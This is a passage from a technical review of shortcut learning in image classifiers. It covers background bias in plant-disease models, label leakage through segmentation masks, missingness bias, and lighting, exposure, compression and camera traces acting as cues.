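Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, used 20,638 PlantVillage pictures in 15 classes, kept at their normal size. They trained a network first on the original pictures, then in a second stage meant to reduce its reliance on the background. That stage ended with equal shares of original pictures, leaves on black, and leaves on blurred random noise. The final network scored 98.97% on whole test pictures, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone.

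From these results, the researchers calculated a background bias coefficient,

$$\frac{A_{\text{whole}} - A_{\text{background}}}{A_{\text{whole}}} = \frac{98.97 - 23.58}{98.97} \approx 0.762,$$

where $A$ is accuracy and values closer to 1 are supposed to mean less reliance on the background. They interpret it to mean that about 76.2% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf.

This formula ignores guessing. A network that learned nothing from the background would still get 6.7% of 15 equally common classes right, so its coefficient would be 0.933 instead of 1. With two equally common classes, even a perfect network that ignored the background would score only 0.5. Subtracting the guessing rate $g$ from both accuracies gives

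$$\frac{A_{\text{whole}} - A_{\text{background}}}{A_{\text{whole}} - g} = \frac{75.39}{92.30} \approx 0.817.$$

If the baseline is instead the 15.5% from always naming the largest class, the result is about 0.90.

With leaves alone, the network scored 96.62%, only 2.35 percentage points lower than with the background included. The leaf and background carry overlapping information, and a network can succeed with either when the other is missing. No version of the coefficient can therefore measure how much of the network's ability comes from each.

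The 23.58% reflects some real information in the background pictures, because their macro-F1 was 0.259, whereas always naming the largest class would give about 0.02. Molhi and colleagues made these pictures by blacking out the leaf, which left its outline visible, and they acknowledge that this may explain part of the score. The information therefore need not come from the paper or the light. This is mask leakage, in which information about the label reaches the model through the mask.

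Some diseased tissue may also have remained in the "background" pictures. The team located leaves by fixed limits on hue, saturation and brightness, and they note that this method can work poorly on leaves that are not green or are badly discoloured. A brown lesion misclassified as background would stay in the "background" picture and be missing from the "leaf-only" one.

The experiment also doesn't show that the second stage reduced any bias. The paper gives all three scores only for the final network. For the network after the first stage, it gives only the accuracy on whole pictures, which is 99.13% in the text and 99.58% in a table. Without a background-only score from that stage, the reader can't tell whether the final network's 23.58% is an improvement.

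These scores are also not comparable with Noyan's 49.0%. Noyan trained a model on the background to measure how much it could learn from it, whereas Molhi and colleagues tested whether a network that had also learned from leaves was using the background. Their network was also trained on leaves with no background or a random one, so its score is weak evidence about the many published networks that were not.

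### From laboratory leaves to field leaves

Models trained on PlantVillage still perform much worse when tested on other datasets. The usual test set is now PlantDoc, which has about 2,600 pictures in 27 classes. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) tested a ResNet-18 on it, and *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) tested several networks, including a small one that Ho-Lam and Nguyen designed.

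| Study | Network | Score on PlantVillage | Score on outside pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | GoogLeNet | about 99% | 31.4% and 31.7% (web pictures) |
| Nalwanga and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 98.91% (macro-F1) | 11.46% (macro-F1, PlantDoc) |
| Ho-Lam and Nguyen | MobileNetV2 | 99.77% | 28.57% (PlantDoc) |
| Ho-Lam and Nguyen | TinyCNN | 98.88% | 13.10% (PlantDoc) |

None of these studies measured how much of the fall was due to recording cues, and PlantDoc differs from PlantVillage in many other ways. According to *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026), most of PlantDoc's pictures come from the internet and are of poor quality, many have watermarks, and some show fruit. Some come from laboratories, so comparing the two datasets is not a clean comparison of laboratory and field. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant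 Disease Diagnosis* (2026) adds that a single picture can contain both healthy and diseased leaves, and many pictures have visible compression damage.

Some PlantDoc labels are also wrong. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) reports removing pictures that appeared in more than one PlantDoc class. It also reports finding no duplicates or near-duplicates between PlantDoc and PlantVillage.

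Nalwanga and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on PlantDoc itself, which gives a rough idea of how hard its pictures are. This network reached only 57.37% on held-out PlantDoc pictures. So about 42 points of the 87-point fall from PlantVillage to PlantDoc remain even when the training and test pictures come from the same collection. Harder pictures, wrong labels and the small training set could all contribute to this remaining gap.

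The other 46 points are lost by training on PlantVillage instead of PlantDoc. Recording cues may account for many of them, but so may differences in disease stage, number of leaves and framing. The effect of the cues could also exceed 46 points, because a larger PlantDoc training set might raise the 57.37% and widen the gap.

The network's macro-F1 for naming the crop also fell from 99.39% to 23.29%, so differences in how a disease looks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Simple colour tints probably aren't the whole explanation either, because the team randomly altered the colours of the training pictures and turned some grey.

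Mohanty and colleagues hoped for more varied data, and a further experiment bears on this. Nalwanga and colleagues pooled six collections from the United States, Africa and India into 167,427 pictures, and trained on 80% of them. The score on PlantDoc rose from 11.46% to 37.93%, or 39.64% with a network that first identifies the crop. But the pool included PlantDoc's own training pictures, and a network trained on only those roughly 2,000 pictures had scored 57.37%. Adding well over 100,000 pictures from elsewhere therefore made the result worse. The pooled network had more classes to choose from, which may explain some of the loss, but a greater variety of sources was not enough here.

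Ho-Lam and Nguyen offer the only direct evidence of which parts of a picture most influenced a network's answers. They made heat maps of these regions for selected PlantDoc pictures. In every picture they display, including those the network classified correctly, more than 80% of the heat lay outside the leaf. They attribute the fall in accuracy to a shortcut based on PlantVillage's uniform backgrounds, though they call the heat-map measure qualitative and note that it depends on how the leaf is outlined. The percentage also depends on how much of the picture the leaf fills. If a leaf covers a fifth of the picture, heat spread evenly over the picture would put 80% outside the leaf.

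## How can a segmentation mask give the answer away?

A *segmentation mask* marks which pixels in an image belong to an object. Researchers use masks to cut a leaf out of its background or to hide the lungs in a chest X-ray. They then replace the removed pixels with a *fill value*, which may be black, grey, noise or an invented continuation of the picture. They usually do this to remove recording cues, but the mask can add one if its shape, size or position varies with the label. This mask leakage may have helped the network on Molhi and colleagues' background pictures.

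### How a mask comes to depend on the label

Maple and willow leaves have different outlines, so an accurate mask unavoidably reveals which is which. But the way people make masks can add differences that have nothing to do with the object's true shape.

An annotator who outlines a lesion by hand may know the diagnosis, and may draw a larger outline if the lesion is cancerous. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025) measured a related quantity, the agreement between annotators, in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* They collected 5,111 masks by 15 annotators for 2,394 close-up images of skin lesions, and compared masks by the Dice score, which is twice the area two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. Identical masks score 1. The average score was 0.791 for benign lesions and 0.753 for malignant ones.

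That difference is statistically reliable, but it is only about a sixth of the standard deviation within either group, so it would be a weak clue to any single lesion's diagnosis. The researchers attribute it to the less distinct borders of malignant lesions. It is therefore evidence that hand-made masks vary with the diagnosis, but not that knowing the diagnosis changed how anyone drew them.

The tool and the annotator's skill also affect the mask. Annotators made some masks in this collection by tracing a polygon, some with flood-fill software that spreads across similar colours, and some by accepting an automatic outline. Masks made with the same tool tended to agree more. *IMA++* (2025), a paper on the same collection, cites studies in which expert dermatologists preferred tighter outlines. If a hospital gave suspicious lesions to experts and the rest to students, a tight outline would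 suggest cancer.

Colour thresholding, which Molhi and colleagues used to locate leaves, needs no annotator. *An Artificial Intelligence Framework for Detection of Leukemia* (Abdallat, Al-Bataineh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for purple-stained blood cells. The software kept pixels with a hue of 110 to 160, a saturation above 100 and a brightness above 80. It then removed small specks and filled small holes using a disc with a radius of three pixels.

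A similar procedure that keeps only the green parts of a leaf would cut out a brown lesion and leave a hole in the shape of the lesion. The disc fills only holes too narrow to contain it, those less than about seven pixels across, so larger lesions remain as holes. A lesion at the edge of the leaf becomes a notch. A model trained on these pictures can learn that holes mean disease without receiving any pixels of diseased tissue. It could not use the colour of the spots to tell two diseases apart. A new lamp that pushed healthy tissue out of the green range would also make healthy leaves look diseased.

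In the leukaemia study, cutting out the cells by thresholding lowered accuracy from 98.8% on whole images to 91.3%, and from 97.9% to 89.7% when the split was grouped by image colour. The team attributes the loss to missing context around the cells. But the background also contains traces of the stain and the microscope's lighting, which may have helped the network on whole images. Nobody trained a network on the masks alone, so these figures do not show whether the masks gave away the class.

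### When the segmentation network takes a shortcut

If a trained segmentation network fails more often under one class's recording conditions, its masks can depend on the label. *SynthStrip* (2022) reports that popular programs for cutting the brain out of a head scan work on one common type of scan but can fail badly on others. If a hospital scanned its patients with one protocol and healthy volunteers with another, a model could identify the patients from errors in the masks.

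The segmentation network may also have learned a shortcut. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* with 3,775 ultrasound images from pregnancy examinations. The operators had added text and calipers, small marks that show where they took a measurement. When the researchers painted out the text and calipers in the test images, the average Dice score (here out of 100) fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for views of the fetal head and from 93.8 to 91.8 for the thigh bone.

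Painting out the marks might have damaged the images in other ways. Recordings of 110 examinations provide a cleaner test because the operator froze the picture before adding the marks, so the anatomy stayed the same. The network's outlines of the head at the start and end of marking still differed, with an average Dice score of 89.1 between them, compared with 98.4 for a network trained on images without marks.

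Lin and colleagues found a different shortcut in a widely used collection of skin images, where the lesions are usually near the centre. Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image, and many add a border of zeros so that the filters can reach the edge. The zeros give pixels near the edge a distinctive pattern. In training, these pixels almost always belonged to the background, so the network learned to label them as background even when a lesion reached the edge. Training on randomly chosen quarters of the images removed the problem.

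Such a network could create mask leakage in a later classifier. If malignant lesions were larger and reached the edge more often, the network would cut off their masks more often, and the classifier could use a cut-off outline as a sign of malignancy.

### How much information passes through the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this leak mathematically as part of a study of ways to test heat maps. One test removes the pixels that a heat map marks as influential, trains a new network on the rest and measures how far its accuracy falls. The new network may still do well because the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class.

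Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after masking and filling. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. With two equally common classes, one bit is enough to determine the class. $I(A;B\mid D)$ is the mutual information when $D$ is already known.

The image and the mask together contain a certain amount of information about the class, and the total is the same whichever of them one counts first:

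$$I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M).$$

Rearranging gives the identity in Rong and colleagues' paper:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is all the information about the class in the filled image, which limits how well any classifier can do. On the right, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, and $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask alone. The subtracted term, $I(C;M\mid x')$, is the information the mask would add once the filled image is known, and it is large only if the fill hides where the mask was.

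A recognisable fill value makes the subtracted term zero. If the removed pixels are pure black and no other pixels are, the mask can be reconstructed by marking the black pixels. Knowing the mask then adds no information about $C$ beyond what is in the image, so $I(C;M\mid x') = 0$ and the image contains all of $I(C;M)$. Real photographs and X-rays may contain other black pixels, but a large black area with a sharp edge is still easy to find.

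Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the classifier must determine whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If both positions are equally common, the background is the same in both classes, and the mask removes the half containing the object, then the missing side fully identifies the class even though the remaining pixels contain no information about it.

| Fill | $I(C;x'\mid M)$ | $I(C;M)$ | $I(C;M\mid x')$ | $I(x';C)$ | Best accuracy |
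|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Perfect continuation of the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

A mask can also leak less than one bit of information about the label. If green thresholding produces holes in the masks of 90% of diseased leaves and 10% of healthy ones, and both kinds are equally common, knowing whether a mask has holes provides about 0.53 bits. A classifier that uses only this cue would be right 90% of the time.

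The identity cannot show how much of a model's success comes from the mask and how much from the pixels. If the mask determines the class, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is zero even when the pixels alone are enough to identify it. A large $I(C;M)$ shows only that the mask is available as a cue, not that the model uses it.

### The size of the leak on real data

Rong and colleagues measured how much a mask reveals about an image's class on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on masks derived from heat maps, without any of the photographs' pixel values. With the most revealing kind of heat map, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second network could tell almost perfectly which pixels the researchers had replaced with the dataset's average colour, so the altered images must still have revealed nearly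 all the class information in the masks.

These masks probably reveal much more than the outline of a leaf does, because they came from a classifier that had already processed the whole photograph. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved an extreme case of this for software that learns which pixels to show to make prediction easy. If the label contains no noise and there are at least as many pixels as classes, showing a single pixel can be enough to identify the class. The software could show the first pixel for class one, the second for class two and so on, regardless of the pixel's colour.

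Some segmentation models receive a caption along with the image, such as a note on a lesion's size and location, and this caption can leak the mask. Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* that in two public benchmarks, software computed these descriptions from the same mask that served as the correct answer. In a third, annotators wrote the captions. Across their tests of two published models, keeping only the size word or the phrase for the lung zone preserved 84 to 98% of the full caption's improvement over an empty one.

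In brain scans, it can be hard to separate a leak from a real sign of disease. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people, and kept each person's scans together when splitting the data. A network classified 71.1% of whole-head scans correctly, and 81.6% when everything but the brain was removed. The team then reduced the brain images to two tones, which removed the contrast between types of tissue. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%, so the network could do nearly as well using only the outline and other aspects of shape.

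Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a network that uses the brain's outline may be using a genuine symptom, but the outline may still be an unreliable cue when the scans or masks change. Some of this information is also available without a brain mask, since a network trained on one two-tone version of the whole head reached 78%. The benefit of cutting out the brain almost disappeared on scans from the team's own hospital, where the network scored 72.9%, compared with 72.3% for the whole head. Two of the three networks trained on two-tone brains fell to 58% and 52%. After cutting out the brain, the team found that measured brain volume differed between the two collections, which could explain the fall.

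### Chest X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues tested how well networks can diagnose disease without the part of the image that a doctor would examine. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection, with lung masks produced by a network, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. The X-ray networks had to recognise an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung and fluid around the lung. The eye networks had to recognise glaucoma, for which doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

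For each collection, the team trained the same kind of network on five versions of the images:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs or disc removed along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs or disc removed
- only the lungs or disc, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs or disc

*AUC* is the chance that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each of the five X-ray networks, tested on images masked like its own training images, recognised fluid around the lung with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93. With the lungs boxed out, the lowest AUC across the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia.

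Patients' characteristics explain part of this. A simple classifier given only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached AUCs of 0.60 to 0.77, depending on the condition. The networks did better for every condition, so they must have used other information in the images.

Mask leakage is one possible explanation. A rectangle hides the outline of the lungs, but its height, width and position still vary. For example, if fluid hid the bottom of a lung, the automatic mask might be shorter, and so might the rectangle. The networks could also have used text, tubes or differences between X-ray machines. The team did not test the rectangles alone or make them all the same size, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

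The networks probably used information that a doctor would not. A radiology resident with five years of experience examined 75 of the X-rays. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found only two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask had removed only the lungs. The comparison is small, and unlike the networks, the resident had not practised on thousands of masked images.

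On 22,004 full X-rays from another collection, the networks trained with boxed-out lungs fell to AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58. Reliance on cues specific to PadChest could explain the drop, but so could the presence of lungs, which were hidden in their training images. Even the networks trained on full images reached only 0.56 to 0.72.

The first tests on the eye photographs showed no sign of a shortcut. The AUC was 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone, but only 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a box covering it. The team then enlarged the test masks of only one class. For the network trained on discs alone, the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0, so every glaucoma image ranked above every healthy one.

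Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by the size of the pale cup relative to the disc around it. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease, yet changing the mask was enough to determine the network's answers. Size may not be the only reason, because the enlarged masks also uncovered a rim of tissue that the network had not seen in training. Either way, someone who drew slightly looser outlines for one class could accidentally give the network a perfect score. This is a realistic risk here because the same experts provided both the glaucoma diagnoses and the disc outlines.

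### When a network mistakes the mask for an object

The X-ray network trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, for all five conditions. When the images showed only the lungs, cropped along their outline, it was close to guessing or worse on three of the conditions. The network may not have relied on the lungs in the full images, or it may have failed only because a pair of lungs on a black background looks very different from anything in its training.

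Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this second problem *missingness bias*. A network trained on whole images processes the fill as part of the picture. As the researchers blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs, a standard convolutional network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, its wrong predictions were mostly unrelated to the original object.

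The patches in this test were random, so the mask contained no information about the label. This is the main difference from mask leakage, which requires the mask to vary with the label. Leakage tends to raise the score when the test masks come from the same process as the training masks. Missingness bias usually lowers the score and can make a useful part of the image seem unimportant.

Training on masked images reduces missingness bias because the network gets used to the fill. Jain and colleagues showed this by removing a random half of the patches during training. Random removal doesn't reveal the label, but if the training masks follow the label, the network can learn to predict it from the mask. A low score on masked images may therefore reflect unfamiliar fill if the network wasn't trained with such masks, and a high score may reflect cues from the mask if it was.

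The two problems can also occur together. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, blacked out whole objects along their outlines. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so the network could name the removed object. In other cases, the black colour misled the network, such as when it labelled a blacked-out prairie grouse a black grouse.

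To estimate the effect of shape, they cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. For sunglasses, the gap in accuracy between intact and broken masks was much smaller with a black or grey fill than with their own method, which they interpret as reliance on the mask's shape. The comparison is imperfect because a broken mask may leave parts of the object visible. They also tested a network trained with grey patches, which handled grey areas well in general but still seemed to use the mask's shape for some classes.

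Covering an object with a recognisable fill can lead researchers to overestimate the importance of the background. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) replaced birds with a flat average colour, and segmentation networks still located the bird's area accurately. The paper concludes that the background alone can reveal where the bird is, but the networks may have outlined the flat patch, which had the exact shape of the bird. On another dataset, the same procedure could make networks label everything as background, so a flat patch does not always lead networks to the object's location.

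### Ways of masking that leak less

No method removes both problems at no cost. The table compares six options for a developer who wants to mask part of an image.

| Method | Label information that can still leak | Missingness bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | size and position | remains | includes background or hides nearby features |
| One fixed shape for all images | none through the mask | remains | includes or hides even more |
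| Random enlargement | differences in average size | remains | adds or hides a rim around the object |
| Less recognisable fill | depends on how well it blends in | lower | computing time, invented content |
| Layer masking | possibly the visible area | much lower | changes to the network |
| Dropping patches | which patches are missing | much lower | needs a transformer, coarse edges |

A bounding box is easy to make and hides holes, notches and irregular edges. But Balasubramanian and Feizi note that a bounding box may cover things the developer wanted to keep, such as the nose beside a pair of sunglasses. A filled rectangle may also resemble a box or crate.

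Giving every image the same mask in the same position makes $I(C;M)$ exactly zero. The mask must be large enough for the largest object, so it leaves a lot of background around smaller ones, including any recording cues there. A developer could instead centre a fixed window on each object and crop away the rest. Resizing the window to fit each object would hide differences in size, but size may be part of the intended pattern.

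Enlarging masks by random amounts makes their size a less reliable cue to the class. Suppose the masks of one class are all 100 pixels wide and those of the other 110, so width alone identifies the class. If software widens each mask by a random amount between 0 and 40 pixels, the ranges become 100 to 140 and 110 to 150. The best rule based on width is then right only 62.5% of the time. The amount must not depend on the class, as the eye photographs show. If the mask keeps the object instead of hiding it, the object's true edge may remain visible inside the enlarged area, so the network can still use the object's size.

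A less recognisable fill affects the subtracted term in the identity. Rong and colleagues replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the directly adjacent ones twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and added a little noise. Their detector network was then much worse at telling which pixels were original. With classifier retraining included, this fill took about 20% more computing time than a fixed colour. However, they tested the detector on randomly scattered pixels. Filling a lung-sized hole this way would probably leave a smooth patch that is easy to recognise.

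Generative models can fill large holes more convincingly, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that they may restore what the mask was supposed to remove. A model filling the gap where a dog's snout was may paint another snout. The joins between the painted area and the original picture can also become a cue. *NearID* (2026) trained a network to recognise a particular object using pictures in which software had painted a similar but wrong object into the same background. To keep the network from using the joins, the team blacked out the background in 60% of these pictures, but in only 20% of those with the right object. This made the black background a cue too. If both kinds of picture were equally common, 75% of those with a black background would show the wrong object. Even so, the network did better than one trained without masking when tested on objects without backgrounds.

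Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, *layer masking*, removes the hidden area at each layer of a convolutional network, fills a narrow band along the edge with averages of visible neighbours, and passes an updated mask to the next layer. The network needs no retraining. The researchers tested the method by removing increasing numbers of random patches from ImageNet photographs. Accuracy averaged over all amounts of removal was about 58% with layer masking, compared with 24% for grey patches and 18% for black ones.

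A mask meant to remove the background has to apply from the start, because blanking out the background only in a late layer would leave much of its influence in place. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced part of a network's internal representation with the version it would have had if a cue, such as the background, had been absent from the image. This largely undid the cue's effect on the answer in early layers, but not in later ones, because by then the information had spread beyond the area where the cue had been.

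Transformers offer a simpler option because they divide an image into patches and process these as a set. Jain and colleagues deleted the hidden patches instead of blacking them out, and the transformer often gave the same answer even with large parts of the image missing. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that this makes a transformer insensitive to the shape of the mask. That may be nearly true of one trained on whole images, but each remaining patch still includes information about its position. In the left-or-right task, all the remaining patches would come from one side, so a transformer trained on such images could still learn the answer from the mask.

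Developers can also avoid masks in the finished system. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) notes that cutting out skin lesions does not always improve diagnosis, since redness and pigmentation around a lesion can be informative, and that segmentation errors carry over into the classifier. It proposes using masks only to guide training, so the finished classifier works on the whole image. This approach is related to training networks to ignore the background.

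## How do lighting, camera settings and camera angle become cues?

Even a perfect mask removes only the pixels outside the object. The lamp, the camera and the software that saves the file affect the pixels inside the object. If any of these varies with the label, it leaves a cue in those pixels.

### From the lamp to the object

Computer graphics has an equation for the light that travels from a point on a surface to the camera. For an object that doesn't glow, a simplified form of this *rendering equation* is

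$$B = \sum_k R_k\,E_k\cos\theta_k.$$

Here $B$ is the brightness of the point from the camera's position, and the sum runs over the directions from which light arrives. For each direction $k$, $E_k$ is the amount of light, $R_k$ is how strongly the material reflects it towards the camera, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the incoming light and the line perpendicular to the surface. The cosine accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area. The full equation replaces the sum with an integral over every direction above the surface.

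In the veneer case, the wood determines $R_k$ and the slope of the surface, and the lamp determines $E_k$. The camera records only their combined effect. A stronger lamp multiplies every $E_k$ by the same number across the whole picture, so overall brightness, the cue in the tank story, is fairly easy to imitate or cancel by editing the picture.

Moving the lamp, by contrast, can change how bright parts of the surface are relative to each other. Suppose the veneer has a narrow groove whose two sides slope at 30 degrees in opposite directions. A distant lamp directly overhead lights both sides equally, because its light hits each at 30 degrees from perpendicular (cosine 0.87). If the technician moves the lamp 30 degrees to one side, its light hits one side of the groove straight on (cosine 1) and the other at 60 degrees from perpendicular (cosine 0.5), so the first is twice as bright as the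 second.

Adjusting brightness, contrast, hue, saturation or gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens the midtones) cannot turn the first picture into the second. These edits apply one rule to the whole picture, so two equal pixels stay equal. If all the oak were lit from the left and all the beech from the right, a classifier could use the bright side of each groove as a cue. Random brightness changes during training would not remove this cue.

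Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, compared simulated lighting changes with image edits. They rendered about 102,000 views of a virtual environment under a default light and nine others, and made a second version in which edited pictures replaced those rendered under the nine other lights. They trained networks to produce similar outputs for nearby views, and also trained some of them to group pictures by lighting.

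With simulated lighting, the additional task raised accuracy in a later test on ImageNet objects from 20.2% to 21.7%. With edited pictures, accuracy rose only from 18.0% to 18.4%, which is within the variation between runs. The two pairs of scores aren't directly comparable, because the second comes from a smaller version of the ImageNet task. The researchers conclude that simple edits are a limited approximation of real lighting. The experiment provides only indirect evidence that lighting becomes a cue, because it measures how useful lighting information is in training, not whether a network relies on the lamp as a cue.

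Shiny surfaces add highlights, whose position depends on the angles of both the lamp and the camera. *The Power of Light* (2026) describes an experiment on this using eight industrial components, including truck parts. The researchers simulated three scenes, two camera positions and three lamp strengths, which gave 18 training sets of about 4,600 pictures each. They trained the same object detector on each set, then scored how well it located and named the parts in real photographs.

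With bright ceiling lamps and no background, the detector scored 35.7% when trained on pictures from an upper camera near the direction of the light, and 61.2% when trained on pictures from the side. In a full factory scene, the scores were 50.0% and 75.8%. The paper attributes the difference to glare. Highlights in the upper camera's pictures exceed the brightest value a pixel can have, so the texture underneath disappears. But the two cameras also show different sides of the parts, and different backgrounds in the factory scene, so glare may not explain the whole gap.

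Light reflected from surfaces outside the picture can also change an object's pixels enough to affect training. The researchers placed a white floor under the parts but outside the side camera's view, so the background in its pictures stayed black. The score rose from 55.8% to 60.9% under weak lamps and by 1.7 points under medium lamps, but fell by 1 point under bright ones.

### From the lens to the file

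Three camera settings then determine how bright the picture is. They are the shutter time $t$ in seconds, the aperture number $N$, which is larger for a smaller lens opening, and the ISO value, which measures sensitivity to light. Photographers combine them in the exposure value

$$\mathrm{EV} = \log_2\frac{N^2}{t} - \log_2\frac{\mathrm{ISO}}{100}.$$

Under the same light, each step up in EV halves the exposure. Different settings can give the same EV. For example, $N=8$ at ISO 100 and $N=16$ at ISO 400, both with a shutter time of 1/30 second, give an EV of about 10.9. The two pictures are equally bright, but the second has more of the scene in focus and is noisier because less light reached the sensor. The settings can therefore leave a trace in the pictures even when the photographer keeps the brightness constant.

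Software may then sharpen and resize the picture, and usually saves it as a JPEG. JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks and rounds off the fine detail in each. It often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

Cutting out the object removes only some of these traces.

| Source | Removed with the background | Left on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | tint of the table, shadow on the table | tint, shading, highlights |
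| Surroundings | visible walls and floor | light they reflect onto the object |
| Lens and exposure | blur and noise in the background | blur, brightness and noise |
| Sharpening and compression | traces in the removed pixels | traces in the remaining pixels |
| Camera angle | lines of the table and floor | visible side, perspective, size |

### The same scenes under hundreds of settings

Kotseruba and Tsotsos built the SNAP benchmark to measure how much camera settings and light levels affect vision models. In a dark room, they arranged 100 scenes, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups or keyboards, on grey cloth. Two lamp panels lit the scenes at either 1,000 lux (roughly an overcast day) or 10 lux (roughly twilight). A camera on a tripod photographed each scene with every usable combination of shutter time, aperture and ISO, producing 37,558 photographs.

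Only 2 of the 23 classifiers were about as accurate on these photographs as on ImageNet, and accuracy fell by 10 to 50% for the rest. On well-exposed photographs alone, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy, so bad exposure explains much of the fall for those eight. Some errors had other causes. For instance, ImageNet's pictures of phones mostly show old designs, and the classifiers often labelled modern phones as iPods. The nearly black and nearly white photographs still contained some useful information, since one large network classified over 70% of them correctly.

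Small changes in the images also affected classifiers' accuracy. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped photographs of the same scene with the same exposure, which look almost identical but were taken with different camera settings and sometimes at different light levels. For each group, they divided the standard deviation of a classifier's accuracy by the mean. This ratio exceeded 1 in over 20% of groups for some classifiers, and in nearly 10% even for the best five.

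This measure probably understates the problem. If each answer scores 1 or 0 and a share $p$ of a group's answers are right, the ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which exceeds 1 only when $p$ is below one half. So a scene doesn't count as inconsistent if the classifier gets it right in 70% of the near-identical photographs.

Forty-three people named or counted the objects in 8,600 of the photographs, viewing each for a fifth of a second, and were right 66% of the time. Of 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, four matched or beat this average, and the best reached 77%. At the best exposure, however, people reached 89% and the top three models only 77 to 80%. People also did better than nearly all the models on overexposed photographs, but could only guess on the darkest ones. These looked almost black on the screen, whereas a model receives exact pixel values, including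 differences too faint for people to see.

These results show sensitivity to capture conditions, but they do not by themselves prove that a model learned a shortcut. The benchmark shows every kind of object under the same range of settings, so the settings do not predict the label. A classifier might fail on a dark cup because it had few dark pictures in training.

### Traces of the camera in pretrained networks

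In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Some were trained on images with class labels, some on images alone, and some, such as CLIP, on images with captions.

The team first measured *encoding*, how well a simple linear classifier can identify a recording condition from these numbers. With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier correctly identified which of six JPEG settings was used for an ImageNet picture more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

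To test for traces of the camera, the team collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split. The subject of a photograph can hint at the camera settings, so they masked the central 95% of each picture. The encoders could not recognise objects from the thin border left visible. The linear classifier still identified the camera's maker from this border over 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder and over 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

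The team then measured *distraction*, how much a recording condition interferes with recognising the object. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test picture according to the most similar training pictures. In one arrangement, training pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all other classes had a different one; in the other, this was reversed. An encoder that ignored compression would score the same in both, but many scored differently. The gap was largest for encoders trained with captions and smallest for those trained on images alone.

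Accuracy fell only slightly in the usual robustness test, where all the training pictures had one setting and the test picture had another. This test can therefore miss a sensitivity that becomes harmful when the setting varies with the class.

The effect also appears with real cameras. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an ordinary digital camera, usually an older one. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among pictures of different subjects. All 47 encoders did worse when the pictures of different subjects came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. Some nearly perfect scores fell below 85%.

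Ramos and colleagues suspected that encoders trained on images alone are less sensitive because their training includes strong random changes to the images. When they trained a caption-trained encoder with random colour changes, greyscale and blur, it encoded much less about compression and somewhat less about the camera. But some caption-trained encoders encode relatively little about compression even without such changes, so the team could not determine the cause.

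### Linking compression to the class

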